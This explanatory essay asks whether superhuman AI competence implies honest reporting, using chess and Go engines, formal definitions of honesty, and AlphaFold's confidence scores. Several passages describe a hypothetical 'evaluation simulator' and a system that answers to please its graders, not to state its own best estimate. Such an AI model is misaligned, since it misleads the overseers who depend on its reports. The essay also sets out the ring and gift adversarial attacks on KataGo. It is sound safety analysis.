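# Superhuman competence and honest reporting: why a system that knows better need not tell the truth

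## What is the difference between knowing better and telling truthfully?

A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations of a game, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best prospects. The strongest engine as of October 2026, Stockfish 18, scores millions of positions per second with a neural network, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), and no human player can match engines of this kind. An engine's output shows which move ranks highest but not the ideas behind the ranking, which limits what a player can learn from it. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls such programs "silent experts". The neural networks in newer engines produce a probability for each legal move and the odds of a win, a draw or a loss, but no reasons for either.

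The engine has competence, meaning the ability to choose correct actions or make correct predictions, regardless of what it can express about them. But it does not report its reasons. A report is an output meant to tell someone how things are, such as a sentence, a verdict or a stated probability. In some fields, systems are now far more competent than any person, but whether their reports match that competence depends on what the developers rewarded during training.

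### Where superhuman competence comes from

Outcome training means training a system on results, such as a game won, a structure measured or a test passed, rather than on imitation of human answers. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) contrasts it with process supervision, in which people check each step of the reasoning. Ought's example of outcome training is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules. MuZero has one network that turns the board into an internal state, another that predicts how a move changes that state, and a third that turns the state into a value and a choice of moves. Training tunes all three together for reward, so the internal state need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game that somebody could read.

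MuZero learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a board game, the program can also play against itself, which is called self-play. AlphaZero, the program that overtook chess engines with handwritten scoring rules, learned chess this way. Its training ran in a loop. Searching through future moves produced a better evaluation of a position than the network could produce without searching. Training pushed the network to reproduce that evaluation without the search, and the improved network then made the next search better. The loop uses no human opinion about good chess, so the result of the game rewards a strong move even if a human judge would have missed its point and marked it down.

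Developers first train language models to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human-written text, then usually train them further by rewarding answers that raters or automatic checks approve. The first stage rewards a model for reproducing human errors as well as human knowledge. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 model, which answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They argue, though they call the argument speculative, that a larger model with the same training would only become better at imitation, so size alone would not remove the error.

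Researchers can investigate what a network has learned, as opposed to what it outputs, by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. For a chess network, they might record the activations over thousands of positions, label each position by whether the white king is in check, and look for a weighted sum of activations that predicts the label in new positions. Accurate predictions show that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it or includes it in any output.

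Calibration is a property of a system's outputs, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

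### Truthful and honest answers

Two standards for an answer are easy to run together, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give each an exact definition. They describe the world as a set of variables that cause-and-effect links connect. One model, $\mathcal{M}^*$, records how the world really is, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, records how the system represents it. The system observes some of the variables, written $\mathbf{pa}^D$, and receives a question about a variable $Y$. The answer $y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. To define honesty, let $P_A(v \mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$ be the probability that $\mathcal{M}^A$ gives to the value $v$ of $Y$ in the light of those observations. The answer is honest if no other value scores higher:

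$$y \in \arg\max_{v} \, P_A(v \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

A truthful answer matches the facts, while an honest answer matches what the system's model rates as most probable given what the system has observed. "Belief" here means only the probabilities in that model.

Their running example is a weather reporter, a system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. No instrument measures sunshine, so the system has to infer it. Suppose the day was warm and dry, and the system answers that the sun was shining because its model makes that the most probable state. If high cloud actually covered the sky, the answer is honest because it matches the system's model, but untruthful because it is false.

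Conversely, an answer can be truthful but dishonest. Suppose the anemometer in the example jams and reads "no wind" from then on, and the system learns of the fault. Its other measurements now make wind the most probable state, but the people who grade its answers still compare them with the station's report. A system that has adapted to its graders answers "no wind". If the day happens to be calm, that answer is truthful, but it is still dishonest because, according to the system's own model, wind was more likely. Anyone who checked only whether the answer matched the facts would count it as a success.

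Honest errors have more than one source. Friedl and colleagues separate them with a football referee who depends on the linesmen for offside calls. A referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes pass on a mistake, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, overrules them, and gets the call wrong with all the necessary information at hand. More competence would help the suspicious referee and would do nothing for the trusting one. (The two standards do coincide for a sufficiently capable system with sufficient information, as the same paper proves.)

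The definition of honesty is weaker than the everyday one in one respect, because it asks for the system's best guess, which can be improbable. If the system gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.35 and fog 0.25, then "sunshine" is the honest answer even though the system rates it more likely false than true. A listener who hears a flat assertion would not learn that. Stating the probabilities would tell them, but Friedl and colleagues deliberately leave stated probabilities aside because language models mostly answer in plain assertions.

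An earlier version of the distinction makes the link with competence easier to see. Evans and colleagues define three properties of a system. It is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. As implications:

- Honest: states $S$ ⟹ believes $S$
- Undeluded: believes $S$ ⟹ $S$ is true
- Truthful: states $S$ ⟹ $S$ is true

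If a system is honest, it says only what it believes, and if it is also free from delusion, what it believes is true, so what it says is true. Superhuman competence is at best evidence that a system is undeluded about its own field. It doesn't show whether the system's statements match its beliefs.

Evans and colleagues point out that a system that states nothing, such as a program that only moves chess pieces, also satisfies these formulas for honesty and truthfulness perfectly. They therefore add the requirement that a system asked about something true should be likely to state it.

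Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for regulation. Checking honesty means finding out what a system believes, which may be impossible, and a rule that punished only dishonesty could reward a developer for building a system that sincerely believes convenient falsehoods. This is a good reason as long as somebody can check the facts. But when a system knows more than its checkers, they lack the facts they need to judge what it says. Evans and colleagues compare such checkers to a hunter-gatherer asked to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. In that situation, a system that reliably reported its own best guess would be very useful.

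### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting superhuman truthfulness from superhuman competence can be put in three steps.

1. Systems that learned from outcomes have passed human experts at choosing moves and making predictions.
2. So what such a system knows is not capped at the level of human experts.
3. So what such a system states can be truthful beyond human level.

The record in chess and Go settles the opening claim. The inference that knowledge is uncapped also looks sound, because the reward comes from the result of the game and not from a person's opinion of the play. Uncapped knowledge is also the hope behind much current research. David Silver, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in an NVIDIA announcement that the harder problem of AI is to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves.

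The problem arises when the system has to state what it knows. Suppose developers attach a text generator to a chess engine and continue to reward the program only for winning. The reward is then a function $R(a)$ of the moves $a$ and does not depend on the commentary $s$. Two versions of the program that play identical moves earn the same reward, even if one gives accurate commentary and the other gives nonsense, so nothing in training favours the accurate version. The developers could add a reward for commentary that reads like a grandmaster's, but training would then make the commentary more like a grandmaster's, and human ability would again limit its quality.

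The argument therefore needs the extra premise that training grades the statements themselves against outcomes, or that some other mechanism ties them to what the system has learned. Some outputs already meet this condition, such as a game-playing engine's estimated odds of winning, which training compares with the results of games.

Evans and colleagues give probably the best version of the argument, and they include the extra premise. They propose tasks that demand superhuman performance and require AI systems to communicate complex ideas to one another, in a physical environment, in mathematics or in debate. A team whose members mislead each other would do badly, so rewarding success would indirectly reward truthful messages, without a human having to judge them. Evans and colleagues compare this with self-play, where a program rewarded only for winning also learns useful concepts.

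They caution that systems that learned truthfulness from such an indirect incentive may also need direct supervision of their statements to remain truthful outside the original task. This seems right, because the incentive rewards messages that help a teammate win, and an answer to an outsider's question doesn't do that. They suggest using AI evaluators to take over part of the human work of direct supervision, but say it is unclear how far a group of evaluators that each imitate a human could exceed human ability.

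### What Alice is thinking

How much the extra premise requires depends on the statement. People can check "White wins from here" or "It will rain tomorrow" by waiting for the outcome. Many of the things people would most like to ask about have no such outcome, and in 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example that shows why competence does not make up for the lack of one.

Developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next because they can compare its predictions with what she actually says. To predict her accurately, the model may build a detailed representation of her thoughts, since her thoughts explain her words. But the developers can't simply ask the model what Alice is thinking, because it is trained to output predictions of her speech, and they have no record of her thoughts against which to grade any other answer. Christiano calls what they can't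 retrieve from the model "inaccessible information."

On Christiano's definition, information can become accessible through a direct check or through transfer. In transfer, the simplest model that gives the checkable answers may also answer further questions correctly. For example, a model that learned to predict the next day might also predict the next month. Christiano calls transfer dicey, and even when it succeeds, people need some reason to trust it, because correct and incorrect transfer can look the same from outside.

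Everyday life has many similar pairs of questions, one easy to check and the other harder. It is easier to check the figure on a bank statement than how much money a person really controls. We will know by tomorrow evening whether a machine has broken, but damage inside one of its parts may go undetected. In each case, a model that can predict the checkable fact may have nearly all the knowledge it needs to answer the harder question. It still needs extra machinery to turn its internal representation into an answer, and a training signal that favours the right answer over a plausible one.

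### Three ways a report can fail

**The system may have no channel for reporting what it knows.** Chess engines are in this situation. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that whatever the self-taught version of the Go program AlphaGo knows is implicit, and that people can get at it only by playing against it. Playing against an engine is still useful. A reader's comment on Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* (2022) describes how the player proposes another move and the engine plays on from there and wins, so the answer to every "why" is that the alternative loses. The demonstration is sound, but the player has to work out the general lesson alone. Engines also output their search trees, which *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes as accurate but cumbersome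 to interpret.

**The system may be unable to describe its own workings.** Adding a text output would not fix this. Kulveit imagines demanding reasons from AlphaGo, which combines a search with a neural network. The search is easy to show as a sequence of board positions. The network is more important, and it contributes something closer to a feeling about how promising a position is, which depends on a huge number of past games. AlphaGo's developers could easily make it display a few lines of play that agree with the network's evaluation. Those lines might convince a spectator, but would give them only a superficial understanding of the evaluation.

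It is unclear whether the network contains anything that sentences could express. *Challenge* (Daniel Filan, 2021) dared researchers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go, and much of the discussion that followed was about the word "know". Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, compared the task to converting an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of propositions. Filan was willing to accept propositions as plain as "it's a good idea to do x in case y", but still thought the task would take a massive effort. Under Ngo's definition, a system knows a fact only if a person can extract it fairly easily from the system's model. By that standard, a system does not know what nobody can extract from it, so the claim that its knowledge is not limited to the human level fails in exactly the cases that matter here. The claim still holds for its competence, because winning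 games does not depend on how anyone defines knowledge.

**Training may not reward the system for reporting what it knows.** Here the system has a channel for giving the answer, but another answer earns as much reward or more. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a trainer who gives a system a long list of answers marked true or false and gets one of them wrong. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits every item, but "tell what the questioner thinks is the truth" does, so a system that can notice the error scores best by following the second rule. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator and prove that the risk of producing one can remain even when the trainer makes no mistakes during training.

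The essay again uses the example of the broken mirror. When someone asks what happens to a person who breaks one, the evaluation simulator works out what the questioner most likely believes and answers that nothing happens. This answer is correct, whereas GPT-3 got the question wrong by imitating a superstition. But the simulator's method would have produced the same superstition for a superstitious questioner.

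## What does a game engine's evaluation tell us?

Superhuman competence should lead to superhuman reports, if it does anywhere, in a game engine's estimate of its winning chances, because that estimate is trained against the results of games. How much a person can learn from the estimate depends on what it measures and how it behaves in positions that training didn't cover.

### What an engine outputs

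After searching a position, a chess engine can output a ranking of moves, a number for how good the position is, and a principal variation, the line of play the search found best for both sides. Stockfish's documentation explains how one procedure produces all three. The program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, and its answers to those replies. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. The full tree is far too large to search, so Stockfish drops most branches early. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves per position out of the 20 to 40 usually available, and it could miss a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would find. The principal variation is therefore the best line among those the program examined.

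AlphaZero's neural network, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value estimate $v$ between −1 and +1. A search guided by these outputs then produces improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

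$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

In the first term, $z$ is the result of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The term grows with the square of the gap between the estimate and the result. The middle term is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so it trains the network to reproduce its own search. The last term penalises large values of the network's adjustable weights $\theta$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, this guards against overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training games and does worse on new ones.

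Only $(z - v)^2$ compares the network's output with a fact that the network did not produce. Averaged over many games from the same position, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(z-v)^2 \mid s] = \mathrm{Var}(z \mid s) + (\mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - v)^2$$

The variance does not depend on $v$, so the average penalty is smallest when $v$ equals the expected result. Suppose AlphaZero wins 50 percent of its games from some position, draws 40 percent and loses 10 percent. The best estimate is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, with an average penalty of 0.44. Any higher or lower estimate has a larger average penalty. For an estimate of +1, a certain win, it is 0.8.

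But the expected result depends on who is playing. In training, AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides, so $v$ estimates only how the game will end when both sides play like AlphaZero.

A single evaluation number doesn't show how likely a draw is. A value of 0 can describe a position that always ends in a draw or one where each side wins half the time. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes a remedy in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Since July 2019, its networks have output separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

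Stockfish's link to game results is less direct. For version 19, its developers used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions, so Stockfish learns partly from Leela's estimates. Those estimates derive from game results, but Stockfish could also inherit Leela's mistakes.

### What an advantage of one pawn means

Chess programs usually display the value estimate in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The chess website Lichess converts this figure, $cp$, into a win chance:

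$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368 \cdot cp}}$$

For an advantage of +100 centipawns, the exponent is −0.368 and $e^{-0.368}$ is about 0.692, so $W = 1/1.692$, or about 59 percent. Lichess converts the figure because a centipawn matters more in some positions than in others. A mistake that loses 300 centipawns cuts the win chance from 50 to about 25 percent in an equal position, but only from 97.5 to about 93 percent at +1000.

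Lichess chose the constant 0.00368 to fit games between players rated around 2300, who are strong but well below the world's best. Stockfish uses a different convention. Since version 15.1 in 2022, an evaluation of +1.00 has meant a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, whatever the material on the board. A post in the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gives the other predicted outcomes at +1.00 as 50.3 percent draws and no losses. If a draw counts as half a point, Stockfish would score about 75 percent against itself from such a position. The Lichess curve gives 59 percent, but the two figures can both be right because they describe different players.

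Stockfish's evaluation scale also changes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records an update in which the developers refitted the scale to about two million recent games. A position that Stockfish had displayed as +0.78 now appeared as about +1.00, though the program played the same as before. With its constant unchanged, the Lichess formula would raise the win chance for that position from about 57 to 59 percent, although human players had not changed.

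Only games between people can show what people achieve from a position. The Lichess blog post *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* used around 4,500 tournament games to measure how well players scored after reaching a given Stockfish evaluation. But this kind of average can mislead about a particular position. The engine can give the same number to a position where White is winning because of an extra rook and one where White wins only by a single sequence of ten quiet moves that few people would find. Lichess warns that Stockfish's evaluation doesn't show how hard the good moves are to find.

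A match in July 2026 shows how much human results can vary from one starting position. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a Go engine that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The handicap was worth a lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* by the Korean journalist 권 (2026). He could not have learned how much of the lead he could keep from an estimate based on KataGo's games against itself.

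The value estimate doesn't include reasons either, because the result $z$ is the same whether White won with a kingside attack or a passed pawn. Researchers have found recognisable chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, but no term in the loss rewards the network for outputting them.

### Positions that training did not reach

Researchers often treat engine evaluations as the truth about a position. Bhaskar and colleagues write that, with enough search, people can treat the evaluations as an oracle, and *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* uses them as ground truth. This is reasonable for ordinary chess positions. The best evidence of where such estimates fail comes from Go.

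In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in four of their five games. Lee won the fourth after an unexpected 78th move. DeepMind's note on the match, reproduced by History of Information, put the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who explained the loss on Twitter. He said AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate stayed too high until move 87, when it "dived", and AlphaGo eventually resigned.

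This type of search concentrates on moves the network rates as likely, so it had probably explored Lee's reply very little. But a 70 percent forecast should fail three times in ten, so one defeat is weak evidence against it, and a proper test needs many games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of the Go engine KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so training taught it to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. It lost to human amateurs but won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50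 games.

In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues also scored these forecasts against the results, using a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A program that gives itself a 99 percent chance of winning and loses gets a penalty of 4.6, while a 50 percent forecast gets 0.69. In the games that KataGo lost, its average penalty stayed above the level for ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary was by far the weaker player, but it had trained on games of exactly this kind, and its forecasts were less confident and changed more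 slowly.

KataGo's estimate didn't help anyone watching the actual game. It might be less wrong as a forecast of a game between two copies of KataGo, since the copy playing the adversary's side might have overlooked the capture too.

The estimate was still honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. KataGo uses the same value estimates to choose its moves, and it accordingly left the ring undefended. Both players in Go see the whole board, so KataGo had all the information it needed and still misjudged the position.

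A likely cause is a lack of examples. According to a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, such rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about other large groups does not carry over to them well enough. People did not have this trouble, and one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help.

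### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with the attack under way. This change worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

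Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined newer KataGo networks that had trained on many more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the engine and the engine then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three:

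| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended engine | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 network) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
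| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, tricked KataGo into giving up two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. The vision transformer's defeats show that KataGo's type of network was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent that plays the way it does.

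The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4 percent of its games when the engine used 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing. But the engine learned to handle the variants it had encountered and not the general idea behind them, which a human beginner can pick up quickly. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

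Engine estimates are still reliable in normal use, because positions like these rarely arise unless someone aims for them. Longer analysis mostly confirms earlier estimates. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares new analysis of openings on a small Go board with a 2024 version, and reports that most lines considered draws were still considered draws, though the evaluations of some variations had changed a lot. The practical difficulty is that an estimate of 99 percent looks the same on the screen whether the position is familiar or one where the network has almost no relevant experience.

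### Does an engine assert anything?

When Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, he added that he only meant the output of the value network. That caution suggests an objection to calling the estimate honest. A person who asserts something presents it to somebody as true, and can be blamed if it is false. AlphaZero's $v$ is not addressed to anyone. Its purpose is to help the search compare moves, and the network would compute it the same way if nobody ever looked. According to this objection, an engine that asserts nothing can no more be honest or dishonest than a thermometer can.

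This is a fair description of $v$ inside the search, but people also use the number outside it. Lichess uses it to draw the evaluation bar beside the board, to label moves as mistakes or blunders, and to check that a puzzle has only one winning solution. Its users read the bar to learn who is winning, so the number is a report, though its purpose comes from the people who display it. Stockfish's developers also treat it as a report. Their September 2026 update changed only the displayed values, which would have been pointless if the number served only to choose moves.

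Researchers can test an engine's report without deciding whether the engine believes or intends anything. They can check whether the number is accurate by comparing it with game results, as Wang and colleagues did. Finished games make this easy, much as laboratory measurements make it possible to check AlphaFold's confidence in its protein structures. They can also check whether the number is honest, in the sense used here, by comparing it with the estimate the engine uses to choose its moves.

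The displayed evaluation could differ from the estimate the engine uses to choose its moves. Suppose a website added ten percentage points to its paying customers' displayed chances of winning so that they would resign less often. The engine would play as well as before, and anyone who ran the same engine at home could measure the difference. The blame would belong to the website, so the objection is right about who can lie, but the customers would still be getting a dishonest report of the engine's estimate.

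## Is AlphaFold's confidence score an honest report?

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It outputs coordinates for every atom in the protein except the hydrogens.

The second version, AlphaFold 2, made the program famous. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in a blind test on newly solved structures that were still unpublished. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

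AlphaFold also outputs a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for each amino acid (residue) in the chain. It estimates how well the predicted structure around that residue will agree with experiment. pLDDT therefore rates the quality of AlphaFold's own answer, unlike a chess engine's value estimate, which is about the game. AlphaFold is one of the few systems with superhuman competence that also provide a checkable estimate of how far to trust their answers.

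### How AlphaFold scores its own structures

pLDDT stands for "predicted local distance difference test". The test, lDDT, compares the distances between atoms in a predicted structure with those in a measured one, without superimposing the structures. AlphaFold 2 uses lDDT-Cα, a version that considers only one carbon atom per residue, the Cα.

The 2025 review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes the procedure. For each residue, the test takes all the neighbours within 15 ångström in the measured structure. It finds the fraction of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5 ångström, then does the same for tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 ångström, and averages the four fractions. If $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of residue $i$, $d_{ij}$ a measured distance and $\hat d_{ij}$ the predicted one, then

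$$\mathrm{lDDT}_i = 100 \times \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\Delta \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \frac{\#\{j \in N_i : |\hat d_{ij} - d_{ij}| < \Delta\}}{|N_i|}$$

Suppose a residue has only four neighbours, with these distances in ångström:

| Neighbour | Measured | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 7.0 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 9.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 12.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 |

One of the four distances is right to within 0.5 ångström, two are right to within 1, and three to within 2. The count is still three at 4 ångström, because D is off by 5. The residue's score is the average of 25, 50, 75 and 75 percent, or about 56.

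Calculating this score requires a measured structure, which AlphaFold's users usually lack. AlphaFold therefore has a separate small network, a "head", that predicts the score from the main network's final activations for each residue. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) explains the details given in the supplement to Jumper and colleagues' paper. The head divides the scale from 0 to 100 into 50 bins of width 2 and outputs a probability for each bin. During training, the program calculates the true lDDT-Cα of the structure it predicted and penalises the head by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct bin.

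For the residue above, the correct bin runs from 56 to 58. A head that spread its probability evenly over all 50 bins would get a penalty of 3.91, and one that gave the correct bin 20 percent would get 1.61. This penalty, the cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, which means it is lowest on average when the head outputs the true probabilities. Training only counts the penalty for structures with a resolution between 0.1 and 3.0 ångström, which excludes blurry measurements.

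AlphaFold therefore meets the condition that the argument from precedent left out. Training grades the confidence score itself against a laboratory measurement, not a biologist's opinion of whether the structure looks right, so human ability doesn't limit how good the score can become.

The published pLDDT is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities, so it discards some of what the head computed. A residue can get a pLDDT of 71 because the head puts nearly all the probability near 71, or because it gives equal probabilities to 45 and 97. Someone deciding whether to rely on the prediction for that residue would want to know which of these is the case.

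A system can also learn to report its errors after it has learned its main task. *SimpleFold* (2025) presents a newer structure predictor whose folding model was fully trained and then frozen. A separate module was then trained to predict lDDT from the frozen model's activations. The folding model could not adapt to make its errors easier to predict, so the module had to use information already in those activations. This is close to fitting a linear probe, except that the module is a larger network and users see its output.

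### What predicted aligned error adds

Many proteins consist of several compact parts, called domains, joined by flexible links. AlphaFold may predict the shape of each domain correctly but attach one at the wrong angle. Nearly all the short distances are still right, so lDDT is high almost everywhere and a high pLDDT is correct. *pLDDT*, a training guide from EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, warns that a high score in every domain does not mean AlphaFold is confident about how the domains fit together.

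AlphaFold has a second output for this, the predicted aligned error (PAE). For every pair of residues X and Y, it estimates how far X would be from its true position if you aligned the predicted and measured structures on Y. In the misplaced-domain example, a well-trained PAE would be perhaps 1 or 2 ångströms for pairs within a domain and 15 or 20 for pairs that span the two domains. AlphaFold also condenses these estimates into a single number for the whole chain, pTM.

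Comparing distances also cannot distinguish a protein from its mirror image. All the distances are the same, so the mirror image would score a perfect 100 on lDDT-Cα despite being a different molecule. AlphaFold rarely has this problem because its main loss, which trains the structure itself, penalises mirror images. But that penalty is separate from the training of pLDDT, and a high pLDDT would not show if it were missing.

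Some programs combine the scores. According to *CONFIDE* (2025), the structure predictor Boltz-1 ranks its candidate structures by

$$0.8 \times \text{pLDDT} + 0.2 \times \text{pTM}$$

With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a structure with excellent local detail (0.90) but a doubtful overall arrangement (0.50) gets a combined score of 0.82. A structure with rougher detail (0.80) and a reliable arrangement (0.90) gets the same score. The combined score is convenient for choosing one structure, but a biologist who wants to know where two domains touch needs the separate scores.

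### How well the scores match measurements

The main evidence on calibration comes from Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. They took structures released after AlphaFold's training data ended in April 2018 and compared pLDDT with the true lDDT-Cα for 2.76 million residues in 10,215 protein chains. The best straight line through the results was

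$$\text{lDDT-C}\alpha = 0.967 \times \text{pLDDT} + 1.9$$

On this line, residues with a pLDDT of 90 have an average true score of 88.9, and those with a pLDDT of 50 average 50.3. This is very good agreement for an average over millions of residues. Jumper and colleagues found nearly the same agreement for whole chains.

The score also distinguishes good predictions from bad ones, unlike a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. For single residues, the correlation between pLDDT and the true score was 0.73, so a straight line accounts for about half the variation in accuracy (0.73 squared is about 0.53). The average doesn't show the remaining scatter, and the prediction for a particular residue can be far more or less accurate than its score indicates.

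In practice, people use cut-offs. Where the score is above 70, the backbone is generally correct. Above 90, the side chains, which branch off the backbone, are usually right too, with the first rotatable bond at the correct angle about 80 percent of the time. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins, 58 percent of residues scored above 70 and 36 percent above 90. Experiments had covered only 17 percent of residues. Without the scores, biologists would have had no way to tell which parts of the predicted structures to use.

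Low pLDDT scores help identify disordered stretches of protein, which have no fixed shape, although AlphaFold was not directly trained for this. On a standard benchmark, a randomly chosen disordered residue had a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90 percent of the time, which made pLDDT competitive with the best programs specialised for predicting disorder. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues advise reading a long region below 50 as a prediction of disorder and ignoring the ribbon-like shape that AlphaFold draws there.

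All of this calibration evidence is limited to proteins that are suitable for measurement, because researchers can calculate lDDT only for residues with measured positions. Proteins that do not crystallise or that keep changing shape are scarce in the databases.

### Confident errors

Even among such proteins, the largest errors often come with high confidence. In *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning*, Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025) examined predicted structures from the public AlphaFold database for proteins that experimenters had solved as single chains. Nearly 4,000 residues were badly wrong, with a true lDDT below 50. AlphaFold gave a pLDDT above 90 to 14 percent of these residues, and to 21 percent of those with a true lDDT between 50 and 70.

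In human guanylate-binding protein 2, for example, AlphaFold incorrectly predicted a helix and a loop in the middle of the protein, yet gave that region pLDDT scores between 81 and 91. The scores can also be far too low. For one 208-residue protein, the average pLDDT was only 72, although the prediction was almost perfect.

The 14 percent figure is the share of bad residues that got a high score. A user who sees a high score wants to know the probability that the residue is bad, which is much lower because AlphaFold predicts most residues in proteins of this kind well. The figure is still worrying for anyone who relies on pLDDT to catch errors, since about one in seven of the worst residues would pass the strictest common cut-off.

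A stricter comparison focuses on the parts of a prediction with the highest confidence scores. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, a team led by Tom Terwilliger of the New Mexico Consortium compared predictions with 102 crystal structures and the experimental maps behind them. In the parts with very high confidence, the Cα atoms were a median of 0.6 ångström from their measured positions, and about 10 percent were more than 2 ångström away.

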